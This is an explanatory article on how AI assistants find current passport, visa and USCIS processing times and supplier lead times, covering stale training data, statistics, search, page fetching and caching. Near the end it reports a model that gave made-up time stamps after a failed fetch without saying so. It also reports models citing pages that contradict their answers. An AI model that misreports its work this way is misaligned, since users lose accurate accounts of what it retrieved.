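# How AI assistants look up official processing times, visa waits and supplier lead times

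## What a published lead time is and why it has to be looked up

A lead time is the time between requesting something from another party and receiving it. Government agencies publish lead times for permits, visas and passports, and manufacturers quote them for machines and parts. A processing time is an agency's published figure for how long it takes to decide an application. A wait time is the time until an appointment, such as a visa interview, and the decision may come later. People who plan around these figures increasingly ask an AI assistant, a chat program built on a large language model, to draw up their schedules.

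Suppose a US factory has ordered a machine and wants a foreign engineer to install it. The US immigration agency must approve a work petition, the employer's request to bring the engineer in, and then a US consulate must interview the engineer for a visa. Meanwhile, the supplier has to build and ship the machine. If the petition takes P weeks, the wait for an interview V weeks and the delivery D weeks, installation can start no earlier than after P + V weeks or D weeks, whichever is longer, not counting travel and the days between interview and visa.

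Suppose the three figures are 12, 6 and 20 weeks (invented numbers). The engineer could come in week 18, but the machine does not arrive until week 20, so the supplier's lead time determines the date. If the petition takes 20 weeks instead of 12, the engineer cannot come before week 26, and the machine sits in its crate for six weeks. An assistant can work out the order of the steps and add up the weeks, but it cannot deduce the petition time or the supplier's lead time, because those depend on how many other people have applied, how many staff the agency has this season and how full the supplier's order book is.

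### What a model retains from older pages

A language model may still give a number without looking it up, because its training text contained many such numbers. That number can be out of date. The US State Department, for example, has often changed its published passport processing times, and it dated each change. Its published times for routine applications since January 2023 are as follows.

| In force | Routine processing time |
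|---|---|
| January 2023 to February 5, 2023 | 6–9 weeks |
| February 6 to March 23, 2023 | 8–11 weeks |
| March 24 to October 1, 2023 | 10–13 weeks |
| October 2 to November 5, 2023 | 8–11 weeks |
| November 6 to December 17, 2023 | 7–10 weeks |
| December 18, 2023 to October 2, 2024 | 6–8 weeks |
| From October 3, 2024 | 4–6 weeks |

The dates of the rise come from Afar's *Passport Wait Times Are Higher Than They’ve Been in Months* (2023). The dates of the fall come from Sumter Clerk's *Effective October 2nd, 2023, the US Department of State Passport Services* (2023), mobilework.law's *U.S. Passport Processing Times Continue to Improve* (2023), Hunter's *US passport wait times back to normal after years of delays* (2023), and Johnston County's *Online Passport Renewal & Updated Routine Processing Times* (2024). The last figure, four to six weeks, still held in 2026. The State Department's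 *Get Your Processing Time* page listed it in August, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Passport Services* (2026), updated on November 2, gives the same range.

A model trained mostly on passport pages from the summer of 2023 would answer "10 to 13 weeks" today, more than double the current range. An outdated figure can also be too short, which does more harm. Someone who applied in April 2023 using January's figure would have allowed nine weeks when the department was quoting up to thirteen. A remembered range also doesn't show when it applied. The official range was eight to eleven weeks in February 2023 and again that October, and Rep. Roy's office's *Holiday travel update* (2021) shows the same range in November 2021.

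A model may not hold even the latest figure from before its training ended. *Dated Data* (2024) took collections of documents that exist in many dated versions and measured how well each model predicted the text of each version. It treated the date of the best-predicted version as the model's effective cutoff for that resource. For a variety of models, especially newer ones, this date differed drastically from the cutoff the developer had reported. The paper traced the gap to developers' imperfect removal of duplicates and to public web crawls whose contents do not match the date of the crawl.

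Local passport pages show how old text gets into a new crawl. In April 2025, half a year after the cut to four to six weeks, Camden County's *Passport Information* (2023) still displayed the March 2023 notice of 10 to 13 weeks. The Missouri county has since replaced it, and its *Passport Information* (2026) gives four to six weeks as of May 28. In April 2026, a New York town's page, *Passport Processing*, still gave 18 weeks, which was the 2021 peak for routine processing according to Skift (2024). Anyone who crawled the web in those months collected all three figures, each described as current.

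Telling a model today's date is of limited help. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested which year a model treats as the present, both by asking it outright and by checking whether it continued phrases such as "In 2024 there" with a past or a present verb. Stating a year in the prompt changed the outright answer in 94.6% of 351 trials but the verb tense in only 1.7%. These tests concern years and grammar, so they bear only indirectly on passport figures. Still, a date in the prompt can indicate that the model's figure may be old, but it can't supply the new one. Readers can't rely on the answer's tone to spot an outdated figure either, because Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, found that measures of a model's confidence did little better than chance at identifying facts that had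 changed since training.

### Five answers to "how long does it take?"

Even a current figure needs interpreting, because agencies publish different kinds of number under similar labels. Suppose an office has just decided ten applications, which took 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 22 weeks. The office aims to decide within 4 weeks and must by law decide within 13.

| Figure | Answer | Meaning | Cases finished within it |
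|---|---|---|---|
| Service standard | 4 weeks | The time the office aims to meet | 3 of 10 |
| Median | 6 weeks | The value that half of the cases finish within, here midway between the fifth and the sixth | 5 of 10 |
| Average | 8 weeks | All the waits added up (80 weeks) and divided by ten | 7 of 10 |
| 80th percentile | 10 weeks | The value that 80% of the cases finish within, so that one in five takes longer | 8 of 10 |
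| Statutory limit | 13 weeks | The time by which the law requires a decision | 9 of 10 |

If the slowest case had taken 42 weeks instead of 22, the average would rise from 8 weeks to 10, but the median and the 80th percentile would not change. The service standard of 4 weeks and the statutory limit of 13 do not depend on how long the cases took. The median is a poor basis for booking the installation crew, because half of all applicants wait longer than that and the factory pays for each week that a machine stands idle.

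The passport range does not fit neatly into any row. According to *Passport Processing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, State Department staff call the range a "service commitment" and may adjust this target as demand changes over the year. GAO calculated that routine applications took an average of 5.2 weeks from May to July 2019, when the published range was 6 to 8 weeks, and 10.5 weeks in the same months of 2023, when it was 10 to 13.

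Despite an average near the bottom of the range, 31% of applications in May 2023 either missed the commitment or risked missing it, which the department defines as being decided too late to guarantee mailing on time. GAO does not separate the two groups, so the share that was actually late is unknown. Even so, applicants could not safely treat 13 weeks as a maximum. Conditions are better now. The Congressional Research Service cites a June 22, 2026 report in which the State Department told Congress that it was meeting its commitments, but this is the department's own account and does not show applicants how long the slowest tenth of cases take.

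### The clock

Every published figure also measures the time between two particular events. For passports, the published processing time excludes mailing. The State Department's processing-time page allows up to two weeks for the application to reach an agency, four to six weeks for routine processing, and up to two more weeks for the finished passport to arrive by mail. An applicant who reads "4–6 weeks" and counts from the day they mail the application can therefore underestimate the wait by up to four weeks. If every stage takes its stated maximum, the total is ten weeks. In October 2024, the department's main passport page, *U.S. Passports*, included the formula "Processing times + mailing times = total time to get a passport".

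The period that a processing time measures can change while its label stays the same. The State Department's *Updated Processing Times* (2023), a notice to the offices that accept applications, states that counting begins when an agency or center receives the application, and that the department no longer uses "door-to-door timeframes". The New York town's 18 weeks ran from the day of application. By November 2021, when Rep. Roy's office gave 8 to 11 weeks, the count started on receipt. Some of the apparent improvement may come only from leaving out mailing time.

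The visa interview wait in the factory's plan covers only the time up to the interview, when the engineer does not yet have a visa. An assistant that adds three published figures together without checking when each period starts and ends will leave out the time between them and make the plan too short.

### How an assistant looks a figure up

An assistant with a search tool first writes a query, such as "US passport routine processing time". The search engine returns a list of pages, each with a snippet (a short extract of its text). The assistant can then fetch some of those pages, which means downloading their text for the model to read. The model then writes an answer and cites the pages it used. Grounding means basing an answer on a document retrieved for the question instead of on what the model learned in training.

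*LLMLagBench* (2025), a paper on finding out where a model's knowledge ends, warns that models with access to search may not recognize that a question is time-sensitive when the wording doesn't make it plain, or may retrieve incomplete results. "How long does a passport take?" is time-sensitive, but it has no word like "now" or "latest" to prompt a search.

A citation doesn't prove that a figure is current either. *US Government Announces Timeline for Receiving an American Passport*, an article on the Ghanaian news site YEN.com.gh, was online in July 2026 and gave six to eight weeks for routine service, crediting the State Department. The department had dropped that range in October 2024. An assistant that took its figure from the article would have given a wrong processing time, even though its answer matched the cited source.

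Fetching the official page deals with that error, but four limits remain: the agency's choice of statistic, lag in the data, variation between offices, and misreading by whoever uses the page. The assistant can't change which statistic the agency publishes. If the page gives only the time the agency commits to, the assistant can't work out from it how long it takes to finish 80% of cases.

An agency's published processing time lags because it reflects conditions up to the day of publication, while an applicant's case runs through the weeks that follow. Someone who applied to the State Department at the end of January 2023 saw a processing time of 6–9 weeks, but before nine weeks had passed, the department was quoting new applicants 10–13 weeks. An assistant could have read the January page correctly and still not prepared the applicant for this change, unless it added that the figure might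 move. The State Department does warn that its times can change, and says it is busiest from late winter to summer.

A national figure also leaves out differences between offices. GAO reports that during the 2023 backlog, officials sometimes had to send applications to whichever center had room to store the boxes, which caused processing times to diverge between centers. Visa interview waits also differ between consulates, so the engineer has to plan with the figure for one particular consulate.

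An assistant can do more about misreading than about the other limits. The passport page lists routine processing (four to six weeks) and expedited processing (two to three weeks) on adjacent lines, and gives the mailing time elsewhere. A model that reads the wrong line or misses the note on mailing will mislead the user, even though its number comes from the right page.

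## Choosing the source and the entry that fits the case

An assistant can avoid much of this misreading before it opens a page. It has to recognize that the question needs a current figure, find out which form, category, office and country apply, and go to the body that decides the case. For the factory's plan, the sources are US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) for the work petition, the State Department for the visa interview and the supplier for the delivery. Other websites can help an assistant find the right form or link, but the number shouldn't come from them.

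### Deciding to search

Models with a search tool usually search when they need to, but not always. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models' training, such as who currently runs a company. The paper's revised version reports runs from August 2026. The prompt did not include an instruction to search, and the models could search at most twice.

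The models searched on 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions and answered wrongly whenever they didn't. Accuracy ranged from 60.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 71.4% for GPT-5. GPT-5 got 28.6% of the questions wrong but skipped the search on only 7.9%, so most of its errors came after a search. Kale's questions contained cues such as "current", and models may skip the search more often for lead-time questions without such cues.

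Kale also tested a setup in which the models didn't decide whether to search. A program ran a Google search for every question and gave the model a summary of the top two results, and accuracy rose to between 85% and 91%. The search engine also changed, so the gain doesn't come only from searching every time. The result still suggests that a user or developer should tell the assistant to search rather than leave the choice to it.

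An assistant could instead estimate how soon an answer will go out of date. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) collected 4,031 questions and sorted them into twelve classes, from answers that change within an hour to answers that never change. A language model labeled each question 13 times, and its most frequent label was treated as correct. Six open models then predicted the class from the question alone. The best, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, was right 52% of the time, or 79% if a neighboring class also counts. These are older models, and the labels are uncertain, since human annotators agreed with them 76% of the time on a sample of 240 questions.

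The paper also separates questions whose answers change at a steady rate from those whose rate of change depends on circumstances. Passport processing times belong in the second group, since they changed often in 2023 and later settled. For questions in this group, the researchers described two situations that called for different classes. Gemma got each one right a little under half the time, but got both right in only 14.8% of cases. For lead times, an assistant has little reason to estimate the rate of change, because a search cost about one cent in Kale's tests and the assistant can run one every time someone asks.

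### Finding the right entry

Work petitions have no single processing time. According to USA.gov's *How to check your immigration case status and find processing times* (2026), users of the USCIS tool enter a form, a category within that form and the office handling the case. The factory's petition for its engineer would be Form I-129, the petition for a temporary foreign worker. One USCIS office, Service Center Operations, handles all the categories below, but their processing times differ widely. The table gives 80th-percentile times from USCIS data of November 20, 2026, as copied in Border Crossing Law's *I-129 Processing Time (Petition for a Nonimmigrant Worker)* (2026).

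| Category on Form I-129 | 8 in 10 cases finished within |
|---|---|
| TN: professional under the US–Mexico–Canada trade agreement | 7 months |
| L: transfer within a company | 11 months |
| H-1B: specialty occupation, changing status inside the US | 11 months |
| H-1B: specialty occupation, visa to be issued abroad | 16 months |
| O: extraordinary ability | 19½ months |
| E: treaty trader or investor | 2 years |

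These figures come second-hand from Border Crossing Law, a law firm, so the factory should check the entry for its own case in the USCIS tool before it commits money.

The category can change the plan. At 16 months, or about 70 weeks, the petition would take more than three times as long as the 20-week delivery in the earlier example, so the petition would determine the installation date.

An assistant that uses the first H-1B line it finds might report 11 months for an engineer who is still abroad, which is five months too short. It should ask where the engineer is, what their nationality is and which category the employer's lawyer intends to use. Some categories are open only to citizens of particular countries, and country also matters at the next step, the visa interview.

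### When offices publish different figures

For some other forms, USCIS publishes figures for two or more offices. The next table compares three of these forms, using autumn 2026 data from Border Crossing Law's tables for Service Center Operations (2026) and the National Benefits Center (2026), and from its *I-485 Processing Time (Application to Register Permanent Residence or Adjust Status)* (2026).

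| Form and case type | Service Center Operations | Other office |
|---|---|---|
| I-485: permanent residence through employment | 4 years | 19 months (all field offices) |
| I-539: "all other" changes of temporary status | 16 months | 2½ months (National Benefits Center) |
| I-824: further action on an approved application | 21½ months | 15 months (National Benefits Center) |

Using an old figure for the wrong office combines two errors. In April 2026, Immigration Direct's *Start to Finish* (2026) listed the employment-based I-485 at 32 months for Service Center Operations and 11.5 months for the field offices. Someone who applied the April field-office figure to a case now at Service Center Operations would expect a decision in under a year, but the current figure is four years. Some guides don't separate the offices, such as Lighthouse (2026), which gives a "typical 2026 range" of about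 8 to 14 months for all employment-based cases.

Even identical labels can cover different cases. On Form I-130, the petition for a relative, the processing time listed for a US citizen's spouse, parent or child under 21 is three years at Service Center Operations and five years at the National Benefits Center. According to a note below the Center's table, its I-130 figures cover only adoption cases, so they don't apply to a citizen petitioning for a spouse. An assistant that misses the note and uses the five-year figure will add two years to that citizen's plan.

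Applicants who have already filed can find their office on the receipt notice, according to Apsan Law's *USCIS Processing Times*. However, Hacking Law Practice advises people whose I-485 or N-400 (the application for citizenship) is at the National Benefits Center to check the processing time for their local field office instead.

Someone who is still planning has no receipt notice, so the assistant should ask for whatever fact determines the office, such as where the person lives for a citizenship application. It should not ask when the answer makes no difference, as with the I-129 categories above, which have only one office. USCIS also posts a single I-485 employment figure for all its field offices. Border Crossing Law quotes the agency as explaining that it assigns those cases in the order it receives them, wherever the customer is located.

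If the user doesn't know the office, the assistant should give the range and the median across offices. Border Crossing Law's *N-400 Processing Time (Application for Naturalization)* (2026) covers 90 offices in the October data, with published times from 12 to 30 months and a median of 15½. A good answer would be: "The published time is between 12 and 30 months depending on your field office, and about 15½ at a typical one. Which city do you live in?"

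The 15½-month figure is the middle one of 90 offices' 80th percentiles, so the assistant should not present it as the median wait. At that office, one case in five still takes longer. A midpoint is useless when there are only two offices. The two I-539 figures average a little over nine months, which is far from the figure for either office.

### Why other sites are a poor source for the number

Immigration guides differ on what kind of number USCIS publishes. Deep Visa Labs' *USCIS processing times* describes it as a range, with half of cases finished by the lower end and 80% by the upper end. NNU Immigration's *USCIS Processing Times Explained 2026* (2026) describes it as a single time within which 80% of cases finish for most benefit types. According to Deep Visa Labs, USCIS considers a case late once it passes that 80% value, while NNU Immigration gives a higher threshold.

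CitizenNow (2026) ranks offices by the "median adjudication time for 80%" of cases, which confuses the median with the 80th percentile. Case Predictor's *N-400* lists the 50th and 93rd percentiles, and Global Pathway gives a "minimum" of 9 months and a "maximum" of 24 for a family petition at one service center. If the 24 months is really an 80th percentile, a family that treats it as the longest possible wait has a one-in-five chance of waiting longer.

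The numbers also conflict. For citizenship applications, CitizenNow gives about eight months, Case Predictor gives five to eight, and Manifest Law gives six to ten depending on the city. In the October 2026 data, the fastest of the 90 offices is at one year. Some of this gap has legitimate explanations. The typical office was at 11 months a year earlier, CitizenNow uses timelines that applicants submitted, and a median is lower than an 80th percentile. But an assistant that compared these three guides would find them all at ten months or less and might treat their agreement as confirmation, when several sites can share the same error, especially if they took their figures at about the same time.

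The most obvious risk is mistaking sample data for a real processing time. *Current USCIS Processing Times for N-400 Naturalization* (2026) gives a range of 5.7 to 12.7 months and is marked "Updated June 23, 2026", but it is also labeled "Sample data" and includes an instruction to run a command for live figures. An assistant that picks up only the title, date and range would make this mistake.

Some of these sites direct readers to the official source. The Visa Tools' *USCIS Processing Times* sends them to the USCIS tool for the office's exact time, and Global Pathway tells them to cross-check there before making any decision. An assistant should follow that advice. If it can't read the official tool, the next best source is a copy that gives the form, category, office and data date, as long as the assistant tells the user it is a copy. The date matters even within one site. Border Crossing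 Law lists 13 months for an H-1B visa issued abroad in its table of October data and 16 months on its page with the November data.

### When the right page and the wrong ones arrive together

A search often returns the official page along with several guides, and the assistant has to choose between them. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, using a set of tests they call TREK. They took 144 questions about fast-changing facts from three existing collections. The best model, GPT-5.4 with its own search tool and high reasoning effort, answered 70.1% correctly, compared with 48.6% without search. With DuckDuckGo as the search tool, GPT-5.4 scored 36.1%, which is lower than its score without search.

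Many of the questions behind the 70.1% require several steps, and the largest group came from a collection whose creators revised each question until leading models kept failing, so the figure doesn't estimate how often an assistant gets a processing time right. The analysis of what went wrong is more useful here.

For each wrong answer, the researchers first checked whether the search had returned the evidence needed. If it hadn't, they judged whether the model had written a poor query or the search engine had failed to answer a good one. Separately, they ran the model again with only the correct evidence. If it still failed, they recorded an interpretation error. If it succeeded, they added the other pages back in and recorded any failure at that point as distraction. For a question about processing times, the test would give the model the USCIS page alone, then the same page along with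 the other guides from the search.

GPT-5.4 had a problem using the evidence in 88.9% of its failures and a problem finding it in 27.8%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 100% and 23.1%. Each model's shares add up to more than 100% because one answer can fail in both ways. The main cause was distraction, as the models could often answer from the right page alone but went wrong when they were also given conflicting pages. Two human reviewers checked 94 of the failures and agreed closely with the automatic labels.

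Kale seems to contradict this. In a sample of wrong answers given after a search, Kale's annotators blamed poor queries for 39% to 47% of the errors, depending on the model, and outdated or inadequate sources for 40% to 53%. They blamed a failure to use good evidence for only 7% to 16%. (GPT-5's three shares add up to more than 100%, so the split is approximate.) But Kale's questions were simpler, and its models could search only twice. The two studies also categorize errors differently. Kale had no access to some of the pages that the built-in search tools returned, so it may have counted an error as a source failure when the model had the right page but relied on an old one. For someone checking a lead time, both studies suggest that models often err in choosing a page.

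Hu and colleagues then built a controlled version in which every model received a fixed set of pages, including distractors (pages that support a wrong answer). The table lists each type of distractor with a lead-time equivalent.

| Distractor | How the researchers made it | Equivalent lead-time error |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated page | They found real pages older than the correct one | Using October's 13 months for an H-1B visa issued abroad, when November's figure is 16 |
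| Page about a slightly different case | They changed one condition in the query, such as "worldwide" to "in the United States", and preferred pages newer than the correct one | Using a December article on H-1B changes of status, at 11 months, for an engineer who is abroad |
| Republished page | They put a new date on an outdated page | Trusting a guide marked "updated this month" that still has last year's figure |
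| Fabricated page | They had a model swap a false detail into the correct text | Repeating a made-up number from a page that otherwise matches the official one |

The page about a slightly different case deserves the most attention, because the usual precaution of taking the newest page makes an assistant more likely to choose it by mistake. The December article in the table could be accurate and more recent than the USCIS entry and still give the wrong figure for this engineer. Almost all the distractors in earlier test sets were outdated, so a model could do well just by choosing the latest document.

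The next table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of the three models tested.

| Pages the model received | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct evidence only | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| With outdated pages and pages about a different case | 55.6% | 61.8% |
| With republished and fabricated pages as well, web addresses visible | 43.1% | 43.1% |
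| The same pages, web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% |

The researchers kept the number and length of the distractors similar throughout, so the kind of page explains the drop better than the amount of text. Pages about a different case lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by nine further points but Qwen's by only about two. The republished and fabricated pages lowered scores the most, but they are artificial, and the visible addresses included obvious fakes such as "totally-real-news.info". Real immigration guides have believable names, so their addresses would help an assistant less.

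The models also relied heavily on outward signs such as a page's web domain and date. When the researchers swapped the domains of the correct and misleading pages but left the text unchanged, accuracy fell by 23.6 points. Swapping the dates lowered accuracy by 7.3 points.

Telling the model to judge every page for relevance, fit and reliability before answering helped against the unreliable pages. With addresses visible, GPT-5.4-mini rose from 43.1% to 57.6% and Qwen from 43.1% to 59.0%. When the only distractors were outdated pages and pages about a different case, both models did about three points worse with the instruction than without it.

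A general request to "check your sources" therefore does little to stop an assistant from using the wrong H-1B entry. It is safer to give the assistant the exact conditions to match: Form I-129, H-1B, visa to be issued abroad, and Service Center Operations. It can then discard every page and entry that doesn't meet all four before picking the most recent figure from what is left.

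## Getting the current page and reading it in full

Once an assistant has identified the H-1B entry for a visa issued abroad as the one it needs, it still has to get that entry from the USCIS website. The model may answer from the search snippets alone. If it opens a page, the assistant's fetcher (the program that downloads pages) either requests the page from the agency's server or uses a copy saved earlier (a cached copy), then reduces the page to text for the model to read. The current figure can be lost at any of these steps, often without any sign in the answer that this happened.

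### Answering from the snippet

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) measured how often models answer without opening a page. They collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training, such as athletes' clubs, companies' quarterly revenue and clauses on drug labels. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered questions about these facts using its ordinary live web search. It searched in all 1,747 trials but opened no page in 53.6% of them.

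In one trial, the researchers asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search limited to PayPal's website, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing paypal.com. Enrique Lores had taken over the job five months earlier. Official websites keep old articles too, so limiting a search to an agency's website doesn't guarantee a current figure.

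To compare models, the researchers also gave Luna and six configurations of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) the same saved list of ten search results for each fact. Each list included the page with the correct answer. The table pools the results of all seven.

| What the model did | Outdated answers | Answers citing a page that contradicts them |
|---|---|---|
| Read only the snippets | 6.4% | 6.4% |
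| Opened a page but didn't cite it | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Opened a page and cited it | 1.3% | 2.3% |

These rates don't apply directly to Luna's live searches. With the saved results, Luna relied on snippets alone in 9.9% of trials, and the share in other configurations ranged from 2.6% to 76%. The model at 76%, qwen3-8b, was also the least accurate on plain questions, so part of the gap in the table may be due to weaker models rather than to skipping pages.

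A smaller test gives better evidence that reading the page matters. Three models checked whether 50 claims naming an athlete's former club were accurate. They either had to find the athlete's Wikipedia page among the search results or received it in the prompt.

| Model | Accepted the old club when it had to find the page | Accepted the old club with the page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
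| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| qwen3-8b | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma did not open a page in any of its 14 failures. A user with the processing-time page open can get the same benefit by pasting its text into the chat, although qwen3-8b's results show that a weak model may still give the old answer.

Walters and colleagues examined the internals of the three models to see why this happens. They gave each model a prompt that stated the old club as a fact, with and without the current Wikipedia page. When a model failed, the page still raised the new club's internal score, but it lowered the old club's score much less than when a model succeeded, or not at all.

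Asking "How long does this petition take?" seems safer than asking "Is it still 13 months?", which includes an old figure. With the saved results, gemma-4-31b answered 92.0% of plain questions correctly, but only 77.2% of those that asked whether a given claim was accurate. The same model with reasoning switched on showed a similar drop, while the other five configurations' scores differed by three points or less between the two kinds of question.

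How often snippets contain the answer also varies by type of fact. The current value appeared in at least one snippet for 90% of the finance facts but only 8% of the drug-label facts, which come from long documents. For the sports facts, the current club appeared for 72% and the old club for 70%, so models often saw both. Open-weight models that read only snippets gave an outdated club 20.2% of the time.

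Processing times may be even harder to find in search snippets. If a figure appears only after someone selects a form and an office, the official page's snippet is unlikely to contain it, so a model that reads only snippets will take its number from an immigration guide instead.

Users can catch many of these errors by opening the cited page, which often has the right figure. When the researchers asked the model for sources, 27 of the 33 citations for outdated answers led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of the 694 citations for current answers.

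The study tested only one proprietary model, Luna, the lightest of the three GPT-5.6 versions, so stronger models may behave differently. Most prompts also required a fixed final line. In a separate check without search, this requirement made Luna less likely to accept false claims, so its failure rates in ordinary chat may be higher. The worst failure rates were for sports facts, and none of the facts tested was a processing time.

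Developers can check directly whether a model opened a page. In OpenAI's web search, for example, the documentation says that searching, opening a page and finding text within a page are recorded as separate actions. In a chat app, the user can ask the assistant to quote the table row that contains the figure, and can then check the quote against the page.

### Figures that a script adds to the page

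Opening the page doesn't help if the downloaded text lacks the figure. Many websites first send a page without its data, along with a small program (a script, usually in JavaScript) that runs in the visitor's browser and fills in the rest. A fetcher that doesn't run the script gets only the unfilled page.

A saved older copy of USCIS's *Check Case Processing Times* has placeholders such as `${result.range[1].value}` where the months should be, though the surrounding text is intact, including an explanation of what the time range means. This copy is official and on the right subject but contains no processing time, so a model that receives it may fill the gap from memory or from a snippet. A January 2021 copy of the page in a US government web archive has no text except the banner explaining that .gov websites are official.

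Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, tested whether current fetchers can read text that depends on scripts. They set up two websites with codes on the pages that no model could guess or know from training. They then asked each service to quote the codes and checked the server logs to see what it had downloaded. The tests ran from September 15 to November 10, 2026, and covered the fetchers that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI provide through their APIs, the interfaces developers use to build on a company's models.

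| Where the code was | Visible in a browser? | Quoted by the three services? |
|---|---|---|
| In the page's ordinary text | Yes | Yes, by all three |
| Scrambled in a script on the page | Yes | No |
| Scrambled in a separate script file | Yes | No |
| Readable in a data block that a script copies onto the page | Yes | No |
| Readable in JSON-LD, a data block that browsers don't display | No | No |

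The last two rows show that a figure can be in the downloaded file and still not reach the model. The researchers infer that the fetchers delete everything inside script tags when they turn a page into text. Reloading a page with JavaScript switched off in the browser therefore gives a better idea of what the model receives than checking the source code does.

The JavaScript test didn't cover Google's fetcher or the companies' chat apps, which may handle these pages differently. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web fetch tool*, the tool doesn't currently support websites rendered with JavaScript, which is consistent with the test result.

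An assistant may detect that a fetched page is incomplete. *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted* describes a trial in which the tool fetched a long programming tutorial but got only its title, a preview notice and a placeholder for a drop-down menu. Claude correctly reported that the instructions were missing because they needed JavaScript. An assistant that receives the USCIS page without the processing times in months should likewise report that they are missing.

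The USCIS tool may have changed since those older copies were made, but it still seems to depend on choices made on the page. Envoy Global's *How to check USCIS processing times* and USA.gov's guide both tell users to select their entry there, so a plain download of the page probably lacks the processing time. To check, a user can ask the assistant to fetch the page and quote the months for one entry, then compare the answer with what a browser shows for the same entry.

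AI assistants can also miss text on very long pages. In tests with pages of up to 2 MB, xAI's model read only the first half megabyte, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models returned codes from throughout the page. Most pages are well below that limit (the median homepage in the study was 158 KB), but a page listing every form and office in a single table might not be.

### Old copies of the page

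Even when the figure is in the page's text, the fetcher may return an old copy of the page. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI store the pages they fetch and reuse them for other customers. Websites can specify how long a copy may be reused, but the three services largely ignored these limits.

To measure the delay, the researchers used eight public counters that only go up, such as the latest Ethereum block number. They asked each service for the current values every 45 minutes for about three days and compared the answers with their own log. On most counters, Google was almost always current. OpenAI was typically about one hour behind, xAI about eight and Anthropic about eleven.

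For a counter run by the US standards agency NIST, most of Anthropic's answers came from a stored copy more than ten days old, even though the website's instructions forbid storing the page. The researchers also asked about 90 homepages that change often. Anthropic used a copy more than an hour old for 65% of these answers and more than a week old for 7%. Anthropic's fetcher reports when it retrieved each page, but the others did not in these tests, so the study has no comparable percentages for them.

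Getting the current page matters more when the agency updates it often. If updates are regular and the user's question comes at a random point between them, the chance that a copy is out of date is the copy's age divided by the time between updates.

| Age of the copy | Page updated every 30 days | Page updated every day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.1% | 4% |
| 8 hours | 1% | 33% |
| 11 hours | 1.5% | 46% |
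| 7 days | 23% | 100% |

Measurements of real pages give similar results. For *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026), Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon repeatedly downloaded the pages behind several thousand search queries over a week. They estimated that half of the pages on slowly changing subjects, such as company and policy facts, change within 16 days, which means that about 2% change within 11 hours and 26% within a week. For news and financial facts, half of the pages change within 15 hours and about 40% within 11 hours. These figures count any change to a page's main text, but a small language model classified only about a third of the changes as affecting the answer.

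For a monthly table of processing times, a delay of a few hours therefore matters little. A week-old copy is a real risk just after an update. An assistant that still had October's H-1B figure in November would make the factory's plan three months too short. The assistant should report the date of the data as printed on the page, because the retrieval time doesn't show which month's table it read. (The agency's data also has a delay of its own before publication.)

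Another applicant can book an open interview slot within minutes, so even an hour-old copy of the page is useless for telling the engineer which dates are free. An assistant that can't get the live page shouldn't report availability.

### Getting a newer copy

Adding an extra item to the end of a web address, such as `?check=1`, can force a new download. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, all three services treated the altered address as a different page and fetched it again. Most web servers ignore an item they don't recognize. The item shouldn't look like a marketing label such as `utm_source`, which Anthropic's fetcher ignored. The user may have to paste the altered address into the chat, because Anthropic's tool can only open addresses that have already appeared in the conversation.

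Developers have more direct controls. The newest version of Anthropic's tool lets them turn off stored copies. OpenAI's *Web search* shows a "live" mode, and tidyverse's documentation for a package that connects to the same search tool describes two options: live access, which is the default, or stored or indexed results only. A company's account settings can also block live access. According to AWS, when that happens on Amazon's cloud service, the model answers from the search index and stored pages, and the answer includes a notice that it couldn't get external web access. Users should look for such a notice before relying on the figure.

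An AI assistant can download the current version of a page and still answer from an old one. After the researchers changed a page or repaired a broken one, OpenAI's fetcher often downloaded the new version, but about 60% of the answers that followed still used the old one. The researchers suspect that the tool answers from its stored copy while it downloads a replacement for the next question, though they couldn't see inside the tool to confirm this. If they are right, asking the same question again may bring up the new figure.

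The services also store failures. Chen and colleagues served pages that returned an error at first, then fixed them and asked the models again. Anthropic's fetcher didn't request the repaired pages during the test, which lasted up to about 11 hours, and the model kept reporting them as broken. OpenAI's fetcher made no new request for about 25 minutes. It then downloaded the repaired page, but in 70% of those trials the answer still repeated the original error. xAI's fetcher picked up the repair quickly after two types of error, but not after "page not found".

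An assistant that reports the USCIS website as down may therefore be describing an error from hours ago, possibly one that another customer's question triggered. The user should try the page in a browser before giving up on it.

### When the assistant can't read the page

Failed fetches are common. On the 90 homepages, the share of answers stating that the page couldn't be read ranged from 13% for OpenAI to 46% for xAI. Nearly every xAI answer still cited the page, so a citation doesn't show that the fetch worked.

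Models sometimes give an answer without reporting that the fetch failed. For one of the public counters, the time stamp on the US Geological Survey's earthquake feed, Google's fetch returned an error every time. The model still gave time stamps, but they were two to four years in the past and matched none the feed had ever shown. A made-up processing time would be much harder to spot, because "14 months" looks just as plausible as the real figure.

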